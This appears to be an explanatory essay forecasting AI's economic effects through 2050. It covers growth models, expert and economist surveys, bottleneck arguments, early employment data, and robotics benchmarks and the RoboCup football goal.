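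The forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale ranks technologies by their overall effect on society. It puts credit cards at Level 7 (the technology of a decade), electricity at Level 8 (the technology of a century), and agriculture at Level 9 (the technology of a millennium). Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel where AI would stand on this scale in 2040. Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. Among experts who had also answered nine months earlier, the average forecast had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average had risen more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

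Since agriculture is at Level 9, the experts' answers imply about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They may think AI could transform the world without meeting the panel's strict definition of AGI. The calculations also differ, since the first figure is an average, which a few very confident experts can raise, and the second combines medians.

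The scale is a matter of judgment, so the panelists could all agree on the facts in 2040 and still disagree about whether AI belongs at Level 8 or Level 9.

### What growth rates would mean by 2050

If output grows at a yearly rate *g* from 2026 to 2050, it multiplies by (1 + *g*)²⁴.

| Yearly growth | Time for output to double | Output in 2050 (2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 161 |
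| 5% | 14 years | 323 |
| 20% | 4 years | 7,950 |

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for the past two decades. At that rate, the income gap between people in 2050 and people today would be roughly the same as the gap between people today and their parents at the same age. Growth of 5% a year would be extraordinary for a rich country, though several poorer countries have grown faster. At 20% a year, the economy would produce more in one month of 2050 than it now produces in six years.

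The date when growth speeds up matters as much as the rate. If growth stayed at 2% a year until 2045 and then jumped to 20%, output in 2050 would be about 3.6 times its 2026 level, higher than if it had grown by 5% every year from 2026. A transformation by 2050 could therefore be absent from the growth figures until a few years before.

### The argument for fast transformation

Buying more equipment usually brings diminishing returns, because there are only so many people to use it. A haulage company with one driver gains almost nothing from a second truck. Machines that could also do the driver's work would remove this limit.

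For example, suppose an AI system costs $100,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend half of the earnings on more systems, the number of systems grows by 25% a year. This growth can continue as long as there is enough valuable work for the new systems to do.

AI that does research would add a second effect by making growth speed up. New inventions raise output, the extra output pays for more AI researchers, and they invent more. If output doubled in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and so on, it would become infinite within 40 years, so something must eventually stop the process. People who expect a fast transformation think output will grow a great deal before then.

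*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reviews the research behind this argument. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek found that growth can accelerate this way in models where AI automates both production and research. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that if AI can broadly replace human labor, explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not, although regulation, physical limits or trouble controlling AI could prevent it. Korinek has also modeled an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

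The autumn's proofs support one step of the argument, since thousands of AI agents did research in parallel and finished in days. But mathematicians don't need laboratories, while a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many agents designed it. AI can choose better drugs to test, and perhaps predict some results without a trial, but the rate of invention in medicine will depend on the slowest remaining step.

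### The argument for slow transformation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they expect AI to spread as those did, over decades and under human control. A Level 8 AI impact on Silver's scale would fit their view.

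Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to use the products well. A game milestone belongs to the first stage. Each later stage has its own limits. For instance, companies and regulators have good reasons to move slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Waymo took 16 years to offer freeway rides to the public, and California stopped the rides a year later.

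Electricity took even longer to change factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and they took about two more decades to reach half. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power around the building. The large gains came in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. If AI followed the same schedule from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its large gains would come in the 2060s.

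AI might not take so long, for two reasons. First, people can use it without wiring a building, and ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users little more than two years after its release, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Second, an AI agent that can read email and use ordinary software might fit into an existing job, whereas companies had to rebuild factories around the electric motor. However, a hospital that lets AI draft letters has changed much less than one that has reorganized its care around AI, so the number of users is a poor measure of how far adoption has gone.

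### Tasks that hold back the rest

Even if companies adopted AI immediately, the tasks it can't do would limit growth. The economist William Baumol gave the example of a string quartet, which needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago. As other goods get cheaper, such work takes up a larger share of spending, and further progress elsewhere adds less to overall growth.

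A simple model shows how strong this limit could be. Suppose that everything the economy produces needs the same fixed mix of tasks, that AI takes over a share *a* of the work at no cost, and that the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. Output then multiplies by

*1 / (1 − a)*

If AI takes over half of the work, output doubles. If it takes over 90%, output rises tenfold but no further, even if the AI becomes a thousand times faster.

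Running the model backward from the growth rates in the table gives the share of work AI would need to take over. If ordinary progress continues to add 2% a year, growth of 5% a year would require AI to double output by 2050 on top of that, which means taking over half of all work. Growth of 20% a year would require AI to multiply output by 49, which means taking over about 98% of all work.

The fixed mix is a strict assumption. People can buy more of what AI makes cheaper, such as software, and less of other things, and AI may also help workers with tasks it can't take over. Growth could therefore be faster than the model predicts. But the result explains why people who expect 20% growth usually also expect AI to do nearly everything, including physical work.

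### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three levels of AI ability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
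- **Moderate:** AI does almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the American economy.

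| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the workforce in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The forecast of 2.5% is above the 1.3% and 1.6% in the two official long-range projections that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, so the economists expect AI to help. But it's almost the same as the average for 2021 to 2025. The economists most often explained this by slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

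The economists' forecast for rapid progress is more surprising. In that scenario, AI could do most tasks better than people by 2030, at no greater cost, and companies would have 20 years to adopt it before 2050. Yet the forecast implies an economy only 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. In the simple model above, AI would produce that gain by taking over a fifth of all work. Either the economists expect extremely slow adoption, or they didn't fully imagine the scenario they were asked to assume.

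The economists were also much less certain than you would think from the medians. Under rapid AI progress, the median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%, with a one-in-ten chance of something higher. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP experts about all advanced economies. Under rapid progress, they expected 5% growth in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. That growth forecast is hard to reconcile with the panel's 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Perhaps the experts think such an impact would be mainly on health, power or daily life.

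Alexander Arnon of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a much lower estimate in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). He estimated that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current output, and expected it to make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, nearly 3% larger by 2055 and 3.7% larger by 2075. The gain in 2055 equals about a year and a half of ordinary growth. He expected the boost to annual growth to fade after the early 2030s, partly because activity shifts toward sectors that AI helps less, leaving a lasting addition of less than 0.04 percentage points.

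Other estimates for the next decade or so range widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thinks most tasks AI can affect are low-value or hard to automate reliably. The OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI. Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 points a year for American workers over the ten years after widespread adoption, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Even the highest estimate would leave growth well below 5%.

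Acemoglu's and Arnon's estimates mostly describe the AI of the mid-2020s spreading through the economy. They are reasonable for what AI would have added if progress had stopped, but they would be too low for 2050 if AI keeps learning to do many more tasks, as it already has in programming and mathematics.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run economic outcomes was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how capable AI will become. This limits what games can add to a forecast for 2050. A game milestone may change someone's mind about what AI will be able to do, but it has no bearing on how quickly hospitals will reorganize or how much the tasks AI hasn't automated will hold back growth.

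### Jobs so far

The effects of AI on employment should appear before any break in growth, because a company can stop hiring long before it reorganizes. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Wages in those occupations rose, which suggests that companies were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they put the gap between young workers in the most exposed jobs and their peers at 19%.

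Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same pattern in Denmark. If using AI caused it, it should be stronger at companies that had adopted generative AI, but they found no such link. Changes in demand or in the supply of workers could explain the Danish decline instead. Companies may also be hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet.

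Karger and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in the most exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022 but wages had not fallen. A 2025 study by Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations was still broadly stable. AI may therefore already be making it harder for young people to start some careers, but its effect on total employment is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

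The economists in the Chicago Fed survey expected larger changes later. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. An aging population explains part of that fall, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. The economists also expected care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57% of the labor force, and industrial and skilled-trade jobs to shrink from 13% to 8%. Baumol's argument predicts this shift toward the work that machines do worst.

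### Robots and the football goal for 2050

RoboCup, an international robotics competition, has set a game milestone for 2050. Its *Objective* sets the goal that by the middle of the century, a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots should beat the winner of the most recent World Cup under FIFA's official rules. RoboCup began in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and chose football as a successor to chess because it has several difficulties that chess lacks. The situation changes while a player is thinking, no player can see everything, and eleven players have to coordinate without one program controlling them all.

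On July 5, 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, humanoid robots played their first eleven-a-side soccer match. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0 (RoboCup, *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon*, 2026). The match lasted one half, according to *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026), a press release from DFKI, the German AI research center that co-runs the Bremen team. The robots were 95 centimeters tall and played on a field scaled to their size (Electronics For You, *RoboCup advances autonomous robot football*, 2026).

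The robots learned their movements by reinforcement learning. Many teams used the manufacturer's movements, but B-Human trained its own for running, shooting and standing up, which DFKI credits for much of the team's success. Teams used to spend much of their effort on building robots that could walk. More of the top teams now buy a ready-made robot and work on perception, decisions and teamwork, according to Yang (2026), in *Chinese team successfully defends RoboCup Humanoid title*.

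RoboCup held its first humanoid events in 2002, and they were much simpler than a full game. It took 24 years to get from there to playing one half on a small field, and the robots have another 24 to beat the world champions. Experts cited in Global Times' *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title* (2026) think the robots are still far behind human players but improving much faster than before. Speed may not be an obstacle for long. A robot at a Beijing competition in 2026 ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record, while the previous year's fastest took more than 20. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports this but cautions that running and dancing are easier to learn than most work, because the floor doesn't react to the robot.

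Most physical jobs involve handling objects that move, bend or break. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that the ability to handle such objects accounts for more than 90% of the value robots could create. Football requires little of it, since only the goalkeeper may handle the ball during play. A robot team could therefore win in 2050 while robots still struggled to load a dishwasher. RoboCup expects no great economic effect from a robot that plays football, and compares the project with the Moon landings, which mattered for the technology they required.

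Language models can now control robots too, and the results show the same divide. In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested nine models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks before being tested with new room layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

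Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse, but in only 21 of the 60 episodes at the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher. When models put a box on a shelf, they did it by squeezing the box between the robot's palms.

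Longer jobs are harder still. The Robots' Last Exam test, released on November 28, 2026, has 16 complete jobs set in places like cafés, shops and laboratories. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them using free-floating grippers and a movable camera. When the models had to control a simulated robot with a body and two arms, all nine failed every job, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. Fable 5.2 did better on separate short tasks, completing 46 of 80. At that success rate, it would complete a job with five such steps in a row about 6% of the time.

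Robotics has also surprised skeptics. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 tasks that children find easy, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. He thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Within four months, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of the tasks. But its robots succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. They also needed new training for each task, including about eight hours of examples for turning a sock inside out. More than seven months after Holson published a second set of tasks, which includes making a bed and hammering a nail, Understanding AI found no announced solution to it.

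As with games, the software around the model makes a large difference. The robotics group Robocurve had GPT-6 Astra's successor stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, then let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that the success rate rose from five in ten to ten in ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost of each attempt fell from $164 to $13. This was rapid progress without a new model, but a person can do the same task in seconds.

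A simple model of bottlenecks gives a rough idea of how much robots matter for growth. In the Chicago Fed survey's figures, business and analytical jobs make up about a fifth of the American labor force. If AI took over all of them and nothing else, output in the model would rise by a quarter. The true gain would be larger, because those workers earn more than average and AI could also do the paperwork in other jobs. But growth of 20% a year until 2050 would require machines to do nearly all the cooking, nursing, building and cleaning as well.
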